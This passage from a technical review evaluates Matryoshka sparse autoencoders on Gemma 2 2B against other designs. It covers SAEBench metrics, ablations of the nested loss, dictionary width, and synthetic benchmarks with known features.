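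Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE scored higher than BatchTopK at every L0 and highest of all seven designs at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues report that all the SAEs clearly beat a classifier that reads single entries of the activation vector, which reaches an accuracy of 0.65, but that the SAEs' scores on this test fall within a narrow range. That narrow range makes the Matryoshka SAE's gains hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues had already described their similar measure as "quite noisy", even with 61 datasets.

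The highest scores at k = 1 also come from a different design, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, which is outside the usual range. ReLU SAEs have the worst loss recovered of all seven designs, so their probing result is further evidence that the frontier does not predict this score. It is also evidence that an SAE can do well at sparse probing without nesting.

The December 2024 post listed sparse probing among its negative findings. The Matryoshka SAE did no better than BatchTopK, and its accuracy did not rise steadily as the researchers let the classifier choose from longer prefixes. A longer prefix contains all the latents of a shorter one, so the best available latent cannot get worse. The researchers suspected that their selection rule was picking the wrong latents. For example, a latent that fires very strongly on a few positive texts can have a large difference in average activation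 between positive and negative texts and still be a poor classifier. The later paper reports a gain at a different layer and with a larger dictionary, but it does not explain the earlier result. Sparse probing is therefore weaker evidence for nesting than absorption is.

### Spurious correlation removal

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether deleting a few latents can repair a biased classifier. One of its tasks uses short biographies of professors and nurses. The researchers train a linear classifier on a set where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then test it on a balanced set, which also contains female professors and male nurses, before and after deleting latents related to gender.

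To find these latents, they train a second classifier to detect gender and give each latent an attribution score:

(d · P)(ā₁ − ā₀)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and P is the gender classifier's weight vector. The latent's average activation is ā₁ on biographies of one gender and ā₀ on those of the other. A latent gets a large score if its direction strongly affects the gender classifier and it fires more for one gender than for the other. SAEBench's main results set the 20 latents with the largest absolute scores to zero. The final score is

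SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set before the deletion, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the deletion has achieved half of the possible improvement, and the score is 0.5. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the unwanted cue.

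The procedure comes from an earlier method in which a person inspected the latents and judged which were irrelevant to the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They tried using a language model as the judge and also tried selecting latents by attribution alone, the simpler method that SAEBench adopted. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the simpler method seems a reasonable substitute.

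Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE scored considerably better on SCR than all six rivals. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption at 30 to 40 per cent. The designs' relative scores stay much the same when the researchers delete between 5 and 50 latents, but not when they delete 500.

This dependence on the number of deletions suggests how nesting helps. An SAE that has split gender among latents for "she", "her", "Mary" and many other words still represents gender, but deleting 20 latents cannot remove it. With a single latent for female words, the same number of deletions can remove much more of the concept. If so, the SCR results mainly show that the Matryoshka SAE represents gender and sentiment in fewer latents, not that the other SAEs have failed to capture these concepts.

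When measuring SCR, SAEBench typically adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after deleting latents, so only the deleted latents change the activation. Poor reconstruction therefore does not directly lower the score, and the gain on SCR does not already account for the loss in variance explained. The Matryoshka SAE's larger error can still matter indirectly, because deleting latents cannot remove gender information that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

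### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two sets of labels, such as profession and gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which the same 2024 paper introduced, needs only one. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five categories of Amazon products.

The researchers train a separate classifier to recognise each class. For each class, they use the attribution score to find the latents that contribute most to it, delete them, and measure the accuracy of all five classifiers. The TPP score is the average drop in accuracy for the class whose latents they deleted, minus the average drop for the other classes. Suppose deleting the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75 and lowers the others' by 0.02 on average. The contribution to the score is then 0.20 − 0.02, or 0.18.

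An SAE can do badly on TPP in two ways. If the dentist classifier can still rely on many other latents, its accuracy hardly changes. The other classifiers also lose accuracy if the deleted latents represent something common to several professions. Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE did considerably better on TPP than every other SAE they compared, as it did on SCR. The December 2024 post found the same advantage over BatchTopK for nearly all dictionary sizes and numbers of deleted latents, so this result holds at two layers.

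### Changing one fact and keeping the others

RAVEL measures what the language model outputs, whereas absorption, sparse probing, SCR and TPP measure what classifiers can predict from activations. Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced RAVEL to compare how well interpretability methods isolate individual attributes of an entity, such as a city's country.

Karvonen and colleagues give the example of making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still completes a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". They encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and use a learned mask to choose which latent values to copy from Tokyo's code to Paris's. Then they decode the altered code, put the result back into the model and let it complete sentences about Paris. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples. In half of them the edit should change an attribute, and in the other half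 it should leave one unchanged.

The final score is the average of two measures on 3,000 new examples. The cause score measures how well the intervention changes the intended attribute, and the isolation score measures how well it preserves the other attributes. The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the field, gender and country of birth of Nobel laureates. For comparison, a supervised method that learns its own directions scores 0.87.

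The Matryoshka SAE has the best RAVEL score in SAEBench. In this test, unlike in SCR and TPP, the researchers do not add the reconstruction error back, because doing so frequently lowered the score by about 0.02. The model therefore runs on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and the Matryoshka SAE leads despite having more squared error than BatchTopK. RAVEL is less demanding in another respect, because changing a few important latents can be enough to alter the model's answer even if the concept also depends on many others. A good score therefore does not show that those few latents capture everything about a city's country.

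### Five of eight metrics

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the Matryoshka SAE is best on five of SAEBench's eight metrics, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200.

| Metric | What the score is based on | Matryoshka SAE best? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Classifiers that read activations | Yes |
| Sparse probing | Classifiers that read latents | Yes |
| SCR | Classifiers that read activations | Yes |
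| TPP | Classifiers that read activations | Yes |
| RAVEL | The model's answers | Yes |
| Unlearning | The model's answers | No |
| Loss recovered | The model's next-token predictions | No |
| Automated interpretability | Another language model's judgements | No |

For the unlearning test, the researchers find latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on general ones, then set them to negative values whenever they fire. They measure how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, and accept only settings that keep at least 99 per cent accuracy on unrelated questions the model could previously answer. Gemma 2 2B scored well enough for this test on only one of the available question sets, so the lack of a Matryoshka lead is weak evidence against Matryoshka autoencoders.

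Automated interpretability is more informative because it does not depend on a list of chosen concepts. For each of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o mini reads texts on which the latent fires, writes a description, and uses that description to predict which of 14 new texts make the latent fire. Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka latents about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents and more interpretable than latents from many other designs. In the December 2024 post, all scores were between 0.84 and 0.88. Latents in the early prefixes scored slightly higher than their BatchTopK counterparts and latents in the later groups scored slightly lower, though the team warned that this might be noise.

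More than half of the 65,536 latents belong only to the largest prefix, so a random sample consists mostly of latents that the nested loss affects least. We would expect this result if nesting improved a small number of general latents and left most of the dictionary about as readable as before.

The count of five also overstates the amount of separate evidence. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP use the same collections of biographies and Amazon reviews, and an SAE with one clean latent for a profession should do well on all three. Karvonen and colleagues say the metrics cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has since audited several of these metrics.

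### Where the advantage disappears

Above an L0 of 200, the Matryoshka SAE is often no longer the best design. This fits the two-feature example, in which absorption stopped improving reconstruction once enough latents could be active to represent both features. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption generally falls as L0 rises, so nesting has less absorption to correct.

Most researchers use an L0 below 200, so the Matryoshka SAE's advantage covers the range that matters most in practice. But SAEs score highest on TPP and RAVEL at an L0 above 400, where the Matryoshka SAE has no consistent lead. On those two tests, the best design at a typical L0 may not be the best overall. SCR scores are not highest at a high L0, even though SCR's procedure is close to TPP's.

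The Matryoshka SAE's advantage on SCR also depends on the language model. It disappears on Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, although the designs compare in much the same way on reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a small model probably represents professions and demographic groups less robustly, so an SAE has less to isolate. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the two models differ in more than size. Whatever the cause, someone choosing the Matryoshka SAE for Pythia would accept worse reconstruction without getting better SCR.

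Bussmann and colleagues report another null result in an appendix. They tested SAEs on ChessGPT, a model trained only on chess games, where the board position supplies exact labels. One metric measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the latents, and the other measures how closely individual latents match a predefined list of board features. The Matryoshka SAE did about as well as the ReLU, P-annealing, Gated and TopK SAEs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse at higher values.

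The researchers suggest that the decline at high L0 comes from the model's activation vectors having only 512 entries. An L0 of 150 is 29 per cent of that, whereas even an L0 of 320 is only 14 per cent of Gemma's 2,304. This may explain why the Matryoshka SAE fell behind at high L0, but not why it had no advantage at low L0, where it did best on Gemma. Perhaps reconstructing a board depends on specific facts, such as which piece stands on which square, so better general latents help little. The researchers give the chess results less weight because they care mainly about large language models. That is reasonable, but the chess tests have the most complete labels of any in either paper.

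### Two readings of the results

Bussmann and colleagues think nesting may produce "more meaningful features", closer to what the language model represents. They argue this because, at larger L0, the Matryoshka SAE has a higher squared error than BatchTopK but increases the model's next-token loss by about the same amount. More of its error must then lie in directions that matter little to the model's predictions, which would make sense if its latents were closer to the features the model uses.

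But equal next-token loss despite worse variance explained is weak evidence of better features, because it can also occur without nesting, as it did for JumpReLU against BatchTopK at two of the three sparsities in the 2024 comparison. The evidence is also weaker because next-token loss is most nearly equal at large L0, where Matryoshka's advantage on the other tests begins to fade. At an L0 of 40, where the absorption gap is about tenfold, Matryoshka is only fifth on loss recovered.

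A narrower reading is that nesting keeps general concepts in one or a few latents, and that this helps on many SAEBench tests. First letters, professions, sentiment and gender are broad categories that people chose in advance, and most of the tests allow only a few latents. If so, the advantage should shrink when a test allows hundreds of latents to be deleted or when a high L0 removes the pressure to absorb, and it should be hard to see in a random sample of latents. The SAEBench results broadly fit these expectations. The broader reading is compatible with the results but gives no particular reason to expect them.

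Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation when they introduced SCR and TPP. Their metrics rely on human ideas of what an SAE should learn, which may not match what the model represents. For example, a model might use separate features for male and female nurses. An SAE that found those features would score worse on SCR than one that separated gender from profession, even though it would describe the model more accurately.

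Some evidence for the broader reading does not depend on chosen concepts. Bussmann and colleagues compared each latent's direction with its closest neighbour in the dictionary and found much less similarity in Matryoshka SAEs. They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions, with a quarter as many latents as the original and about four active at a time. For the largest dictionaries in this experiment, with 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. The BatchTopK latents therefore share more components, as we would expect if many specific latents had absorbed the same general features.

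Less overlap does not guarantee that the directions are the right ones. Principal component analysis produces perpendicular directions, yet Karvonen and colleagues found its components much less interpretable than SAE latents. The meta-SAE result supports the claim that nesting reduces absorption and composition, but it cannot show that the model uses the resulting features.

RAVEL comes closest to showing this, because it is the only one of the five favourable metrics whose score depends on how the model answers after a change to the latents. Even if the narrower reading is correct, there is good reason to choose a Matryoshka SAE when looking for a single latent for gender or sentiment in a model like Gemma 2 2B at an ordinary L0. There is much less evidence about which features the model computes with, since RAVEL tests only six attributes of cities and Nobel laureates.

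## Ablations and dictionary width: strengthening and weakening the nesting

Changing only the strength of the nesting can show to what extent better reconstruction comes at the expense of cleaner concepts. Comparisons between designs such as TopK and Gated SAEs can't isolate this tradeoff because the designs differ in several ways at once. If nesting trades reconstruction for cleaner concepts, weaker nesting should improve reconstruction and worsen absorption and SCR, and stronger nesting should do the opposite.

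Bussmann and colleagues ran ablations on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing one part of the nested loss at a time. They trained each variant on 200 million tokens, rather than the 500 million used in the main comparison. Most variants have 65,536 latents, because the differences were clearer at that size than at about 16,000.

### Weaker nesting

The standard loss weights every prefix's error equally. One variant weights each error by the number of latents the prefix adds. With three prefixes covering 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the dictionary, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. With the standard five prefixes, the smallest prefix's share of the total weight falls from 20 to 3 per cent, and the full dictionary's share rises from 20 to 53 per cent.

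The weighted variant had about the same next-token loss as BatchTopK, and a lower loss than the standard Matryoshka SAE on this token budget. But it did worse than the standard version on absorption and SCR.

With three prefixes instead of five, the smallest prefix holds an eighth of the dictionary, or 8,192 latents, four times as many as usual. This change also improved loss recovered and worsened absorption and SCR. Two different ways of weakening the nesting moved the scores in the same directions, which is good evidence that the nesting causes the trade-off.

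Bussmann and colleagues still recommend equal weights, arguing that the gap in next-token loss closes with more training, a larger L0 or a larger dictionary. This is convincing at an L0 of 160. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE was still behind four other designs on loss recovered after 500 million tokens, so anyone who needs accurate predictions at that sparsity loses some accuracy by using it.

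### Stronger nesting

The same team tried ten prefixes instead of the standard five. The smallest had 384 latents, and four had fewer than 4,096, compared with one in the standard setup. Absorption improved slightly, but scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability became significantly worse.

The standard version's absorption rate was already only 0.05 at an L0 of 40 in the main comparison, so there was little left to remove. Small prefixes also encourage hedging, which blurs latents and should make them harder to describe. This may be why automated interpretability fell, but the experiment did not measure hedging. It also changed the number of prefixes and their sizes together, so it cannot separate their effects.

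Another variant stops gradients between groups of latents, so errors from the larger prefixes no longer adjust the early latents. Each group learns only to reduce the error left by the groups before it. The first group therefore learns much as a small SAE would on its own, and should hedge more.

At low L0, stopping the gradients improved absorption further, but the scores for loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR all got worse. In a comment on *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the December 2024 forum post, another researcher who had trained Matryoshka SAEs reported that stopping the gradients made later latents much less interpretable. Reducing the gradients seemed to have the same effect, which the researcher could not explain.

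Choosing prefix lengths at random changes the boundaries between groups without clearly making the nesting stronger or weaker. Bussmann and colleagues compared random and fixed prefixes in SAEs with about 16,000 latents, using three, five or ten prefixes. They drew the random lengths for each batch from a distribution that favours short prefixes. Random prefixes scored similarly to fixed ones, but slightly worse on SCR and sparse probing, so the benefits of nesting do not seem to depend on exactly where the boundaries fall.

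The table compares each variant with the standard Matryoshka SAE. A dash means that the team's discussion mentions no difference.

| Change | Loss recovered | Absorption | SCR | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by group size | Better | Worse | Worse | – |
| Three prefixes | Better | Worse | Worse | – |
| Ten prefixes | Much worse | Slightly better | – | – |
| Stopped gradients | Worse | Better at low L0 | Worse | Worse |
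| Random prefixes | Similar | Similar | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |

Weakening the nesting by weighting the loss by group size produced the expected trade-off, with better loss recovered but worse absorption and SCR. Strengthening the nesting mostly did not produce the expected trade-off. Stopping gradients lowered both loss recovered and SCR, and using ten prefixes gave up a lot of reconstruction for a small gain on absorption. Someone choosing by loss recovered would therefore prefer group-size weighting to the standard loss, despite its worse absorption and SCR. They would also reject stopped gradients, which the SCR and sparse probing results support.

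Absorption and SCR also gave conflicting results when gradients were stopped, although both are meant to measure how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts. A low absorption rate is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary isolates concepts well. The smaller differences in the table may just be variation between random seeds.

### Balancing absorption against hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weights more finely by multiplying each prefix's error by its own coefficient β. Setting every β to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the last to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

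In the two-feature example, the coefficient β multiplies the error of the first prefix. With a budget of 0.20 active latents per input, the absorbed dictionary has a loss of 0.1β, and the dictionary that hedges by tilting the parent has a loss of 0.0375(1 + β). Absorption therefore gives a lower loss than hedging when β is below 0.6, and a higher loss when β is above 0.6.

Chanin and colleagues looked for a balance between absorption and hedging in artificial data with one parent feature and three children. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and each child on 15% of those. Their SAE had four latents and one inner prefix containing only the first latent. With β at 0, the parent's encoder acquired negative components of the child features, which is absorption. With stopped gradients, which they treat as an infinite β, it acquired positive components, which is hedging. At β = 0.25 the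 two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly.

Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment tested whether a good dictionary stays good under a given β, but not whether training would reach that dictionary from a random start.

The children in this data are also equally common, which is unrealistic. When the researchers made them occur on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single β worked for all three. At the best value they found, about 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest. They suggested learning a separate coefficient for each latent but did not try it.

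On Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, an L0 of 40 and five prefixes on 500 million tokens. The full dictionary's error always has a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix has the weight of the next larger one times a fixed multiplier:

| Prefix | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 0.75 | Multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 512 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 1 |
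| 2,048 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 32,768 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each multiplier they trained ten SAEs from different random seeds, making this the best-replicated experiment on the nested loss. A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on TPP, sparse probing and the number of latents that share a first letter, and it kept a good absorption score.

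SCR was the exception, with better scores at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues call this strange, since SCR and TPP should measure the same thing, and say they do not fully understand it. The result is also hard to reconcile with the drop in SCR under stopped gradients, which amount to an infinite weight on the inner prefixes. Perhaps SCR is best at some strength between the standard loss and stopped gradients. The two experiments also used different prefixes and dictionary sizes, which may explain the conflict instead.

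Bussmann and colleagues weighted the standard five prefixes by group size, which gives nearly the same relative weights as a multiplier of 0.5. They compared this with equal weights and may have overshot the best setting. If reconstruction also improves at a multiplier of 0.75, as it did under their weighting, then slightly weaker nesting is better on both the sparsity–reconstruction frontier and several downstream tests. The standard Matryoshka SAE would then lose more reconstruction quality than necessary.

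Other settings might reduce the loss in reconstruction quality. One is a fixed number of active latents in each group, which Bussmann and colleagues say nobody had studied. In the December 2024 post's SAE, about two-thirds of the active latents came from the first 2,304 of its 36,864 latents, although the design did not require that share.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, changed the auxiliary loss used to revive latents that have stopped firing. The usual loss trains these latents to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses. But a dead latent in the smallest prefix should help reduce that prefix's much larger error, so *SynthSAEBench* computes a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix. This worked better, especially at low L0. Some of the Matryoshka SAE's weakness at low L0 may therefore come from a training method designed for ordinary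 SAEs, though nobody has shown this on Gemma.

### Wider dictionaries

Absorption needs specific latents that can take over from general ones, and a wider dictionary has more such specific latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaged the scores over L0 values from 40 to 200. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose with width for every design. Absorption got worse for all, but only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for the Matryoshka SAE.

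Within a single design, reconstruction improves and absorption gets worse as width increases, so widening an ordinary SAE to improve reconstruction will probably make its general latents less reliable. Researchers call it inverse scaling when a larger model or dictionary does worse.

The pattern continues in much larger dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. These SAEs are not nested, so the results don't show whether nesting still solves the problem at a million latents.

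The evidence on SCR is less consistent than the evidence on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues write that the Matryoshka SAE is the only design whose disentanglement improves with scale, but their appendix shows that SCR also improves for ReLU SAEs between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. ReLU SAEs start with the lowest scores of any design, so they have more room to improve. In the December 2024 post's layer 8 experiment, BatchTopK's SCR stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew from 2,304 to 36,864 latents. Its absorption rose steeply, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed near 0.03.

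The Matryoshka SAE's improvement may have an explanation unrelated to absorption. If every dictionary is divided in the standard proportions, the smallest prefix grows from 128 latents in a 4,096-latent SAE to 2,048 in a 65,536-latent one. Hedging may therefore badly blur the early latents of a small Matryoshka SAE, and widening the dictionary would sharpen them.

This explanation cannot be complete, because the five Matryoshka sizes in the December 2024 post are prefixes of one trained SAE. Their first 2,304 latents are identical, yet SCR improved with longer prefixes.

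### Does a fixed number of deletions penalise wide SAEs?

SCR deletes 20 latents regardless of dictionary size, which is about 0.5% of a 4,000-latent SAE and 0.03% of a 65,000-latent one. Wide SAEs might therefore score worse simply because the test removes a smaller share of their latents.

Karvonen and colleagues respond to this objection by varying the number of deletions from 5 to 500. Most of the ordinary designs still did worse with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, so the decline is not specific to 20 deletions. But each number of deletions still removes a smaller share of the wider SAE's latents. Comparing, say, 20 deletions in the smaller SAE with 80 in the larger one would address the objection directly.

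A better answer is that the comparison should not hold the share of latents deleted fixed. Most latents in either SAE have nothing to do with gender, and adding more of them should not make gender harder to remove. If the wider SAE needs more deletions, that is because it spreads gender over more latents, which is the failure SCR is meant to detect. The Matryoshka SAE's score also rises with width, so a fixed number of deletions does not necessarily make the score fall. The objection does not apply to absorption, which involves no deletions.

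### Training budget and cost

All the SAEs in the width comparison were trained on the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, each latent activates about 5 million times on average in a 4,096-latent dictionary but only about 300,000 times in a 65,536-latent one, so the wide SAEs may be less well trained. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with about 16,000 latents reached most of their final scores by 50 million tokens, but they warn that larger dictionaries may need more. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not systematically reduce absorption, so undertraining is unlikely to have caused the rise in absorption. It could have contributed more to the fall in SCR.

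Training a Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes takes about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE of the same width, and the extra time depends on the number of prefixes. But Bussmann and colleagues note that the recommended practice with ordinary SAEs is to train several sizes and evaluate each. If training time is proportional to width, training all five of their BatchTopK SAEs takes about 1.9 times as long as training only the largest, which has 36,864 latents. One Matryoshka SAE takes about 1.5 times as long, so training it instead of the five saves roughly a fifth of the time.

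However, the Matryoshka SAE's shorter prefixes explain less variance than separately trained BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and L0, and the gap in next-token loss is largest for the shortest prefixes. A researcher who wants a small dictionary mainly for accurate reconstruction is better off training one separately.

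## Synthetic data where the true features are known

Researchers cannot compare an SAE's latents with a language model's true features, because no list of those features exists. With synthetic data, they choose the feature directions themselves, add them up to make artificial activations, and train SAEs on only those sums. They can then check how closely each SAE has recovered the original directions.

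### A tree of 20 features

Bussmann and colleagues built a small dataset of this kind from 20 features arranged in a tree, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. A feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "comma" implies "punctuation mark". An input has about 1.2 active features on average. They trained an ordinary ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on this data, each with 20 latents.

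In the ordinary SAE, the parents' latents stopped firing whenever a child's latent fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents kept firing regardless of which children were active, and each latent's direction closely matched one true feature. The directions still overlapped slightly with other features, as we would expect from hedging, but the team did not investigate the cause.

The experiment shows that nesting can prevent absorption, but it doesn't show how common absorption is. The team describes the data as "designed to exhibit feature absorption". Every feature belongs to the tree, and the dictionary has exactly one latent for each. The training program also steered the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity towards the true average of 1.2338 active features. The paper lists this only for the Matryoshka SAE, so part of that SAE's success may not come from nesting.

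### A larger dataset with overlapping features

*SynthSAEBench*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and combines hierarchy with correlation and overlap. Its program generates each artificial activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each feature, with slight correlations between features, and make the feature active if its number exceeds a threshold. Rare features have high thresholds.
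2. Turn off every feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of the same parent are active, keep one at random.
3. Give each active feature a strength, typically around 4 or 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a constant vector.

Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees with four levels, and the rest belong to no tree. Base rates range from 0.05% to 40% of inputs, and an average of 34 features are active per input.

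Cosine similarity measures how much two directions overlap, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

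### Measuring recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) scores the decoder by pairing each latent with a different true feature and averaging the absolute cosine similarity between their directions. The pairs are chosen to make this average as high as possible. Random directions would score about 0.15 instead of 0, because almost any direction in this space is that close to some feature.

F1 measures how well the encoder detects the true features. Each latent is matched to the feature closest to its direction and counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The reported F1 is the average across latents.

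The two-feature example from the theory section shows how the measures respond to absorption and hedging:

| Dictionary | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Parent tilted by 1/7 of the child | 0.995 | 1 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the second latent points halfway between parent and child, so its similarity with the child is 0.71. The parent's latent fires on three-quarters of the parent's occurrences, which gives it an F1 of 0.86. In the tilted dictionary, both latents fire on exactly the right inputs, and the tilt barely changes the direction. Absorption therefore lowers both scores much more than slight hedging does, so the scores favour a design that accepts some hedging to reduce absorption.

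### Reconstruction and recovery in five designs

The *SynthSAEBench* experiments compare ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one at a time. The researchers trained each design on 200 million samples at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained the same five designs over the same range and also used this data to test SAEBench's metrics. Its 35 SAEs had MCCs from 0.56 to 0.79. The table combines the first paper's rankings with the second paper's account of how F1 changes with L0.

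| Design | Variance explained | MCC and F1 | F1 as L0 rises from 15 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor | Falls |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate | Falls |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best | Peaks at about 25–30 |
| ReLU | Poor | Poor | Falls |

The Matryoshka SAE therefore recovers features best despite worse reconstruction, just as it leads on several SAEBench tests. Choosing by the sparsity–reconstruction frontier would favor Matching Pursuit and reject the Matryoshka SAE, but it would still correctly rank BatchTopK and JumpReLU above ReLU, which is poor at both reconstruction and feature recovery.

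The Matryoshka SAE's lead has exceptions. Its scores drop at low L0, where many of its latents almost stop firing, even with an auxiliary loss that the researchers modified for nested dictionaries. They see this as a training problem rather than a basic limit of the design. When they made feature strengths vary much more from input to input, with a standard deviation of up to 10, ReLU SAEs had the best MCC, which they could not explain.

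No design comes close to perfect recovery. The Matryoshka SAE's best F1 is about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features average 0.974. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because each classifier had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1, while a latent counts as firing however weak its activation is.

The best L0 also depends on whether dictionaries are scored by MCC or F1. As L0 rises, latents fire on more of their features' occurrences but also fire more often when the feature is absent. For most designs the false firings have the larger effect, so F1 falls. MCC measures only the latents' directions, which stay about as accurate or improve slightly. A researcher who wants to steer a model along a latent's direction might therefore choose a higher L0 than one who wants to use the latent to detect a concept.

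### How Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit overlap

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the activation, subtracts that component, and repeats with what remains until it has made k selections. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents from the original activation in one step, so it cannot pick a latent to fit the error that the others leave.

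*SynthSAEBench* tested how overlap affects each design by varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, from a baseline of 768, while keeping L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap increased, variance explained fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose. But Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell, so its better reconstruction did not come from finding more of the true features.

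A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the 4,096 latents had random directions, unrelated to any feature. In 256 dimensions, the best-fitting latent would remove about 5% of the remaining squared length at each step, so 25 steps would remove about three-quarters of it. In 1,536 dimensions, each step would remove just under 1%, and 25 steps would remove about a fifth. When directions are crowded together, choosing latents one after another can fit almost any vector fairly well, so good reconstruction is weaker evidence about the dictionary.

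The researchers suggest that this could explain why more elaborate encoders have rarely improved on the simple one. They also cite Chanin's earlier experiments on language models, in which Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed very well but scored poorly on SAEBench. The frontier may therefore be least reliable for comparing designs with different kinds of encoder. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs use the same encoder, so this problem does not affect the comparison between them.

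### When L0 is too low or too high

A frontier plot ranks designs at each value of L0, which is left as a free choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active, and that an SAE trained at another value learns the wrong features.

The researchers' smallest experiment has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction. With negative correlations, they took on a negative amount of it.

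This is the same incentive as in hedging, except that the SAE has too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary. Negative correlations are common in language. In the researchers' example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

A larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 tested errors in both directions:

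| L0 in training | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features, and those for common features were worst |
| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

The researchers also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. The hand-built SAE had a higher error than the trained one below an L0 of 11. In this range, a frontier plot would lead researchers to reject a training method that recovered every feature perfectly.

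More training would not solve this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error, so some small changes to it reduce the loss. Correcting L0 late in training did not fully work. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11 still had many wrong latents, while those that started at 20 recovered the true features.

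When designs are compared at the same L0 and that L0 is too low for the data, the design with the lower error may just be better at mixing features. The best L0 can also differ between designs. In the larger synthetic dataset, the Matryoshka SAE's F1 peaked at an L0 of 25–30, while the other designs did best at 15, the lowest value tested. Comparing them only at 15 or only at 30 would therefore understate the designs that peak elsewhere. It is fairer to compare each design at its own best L0 as well as across the whole range.

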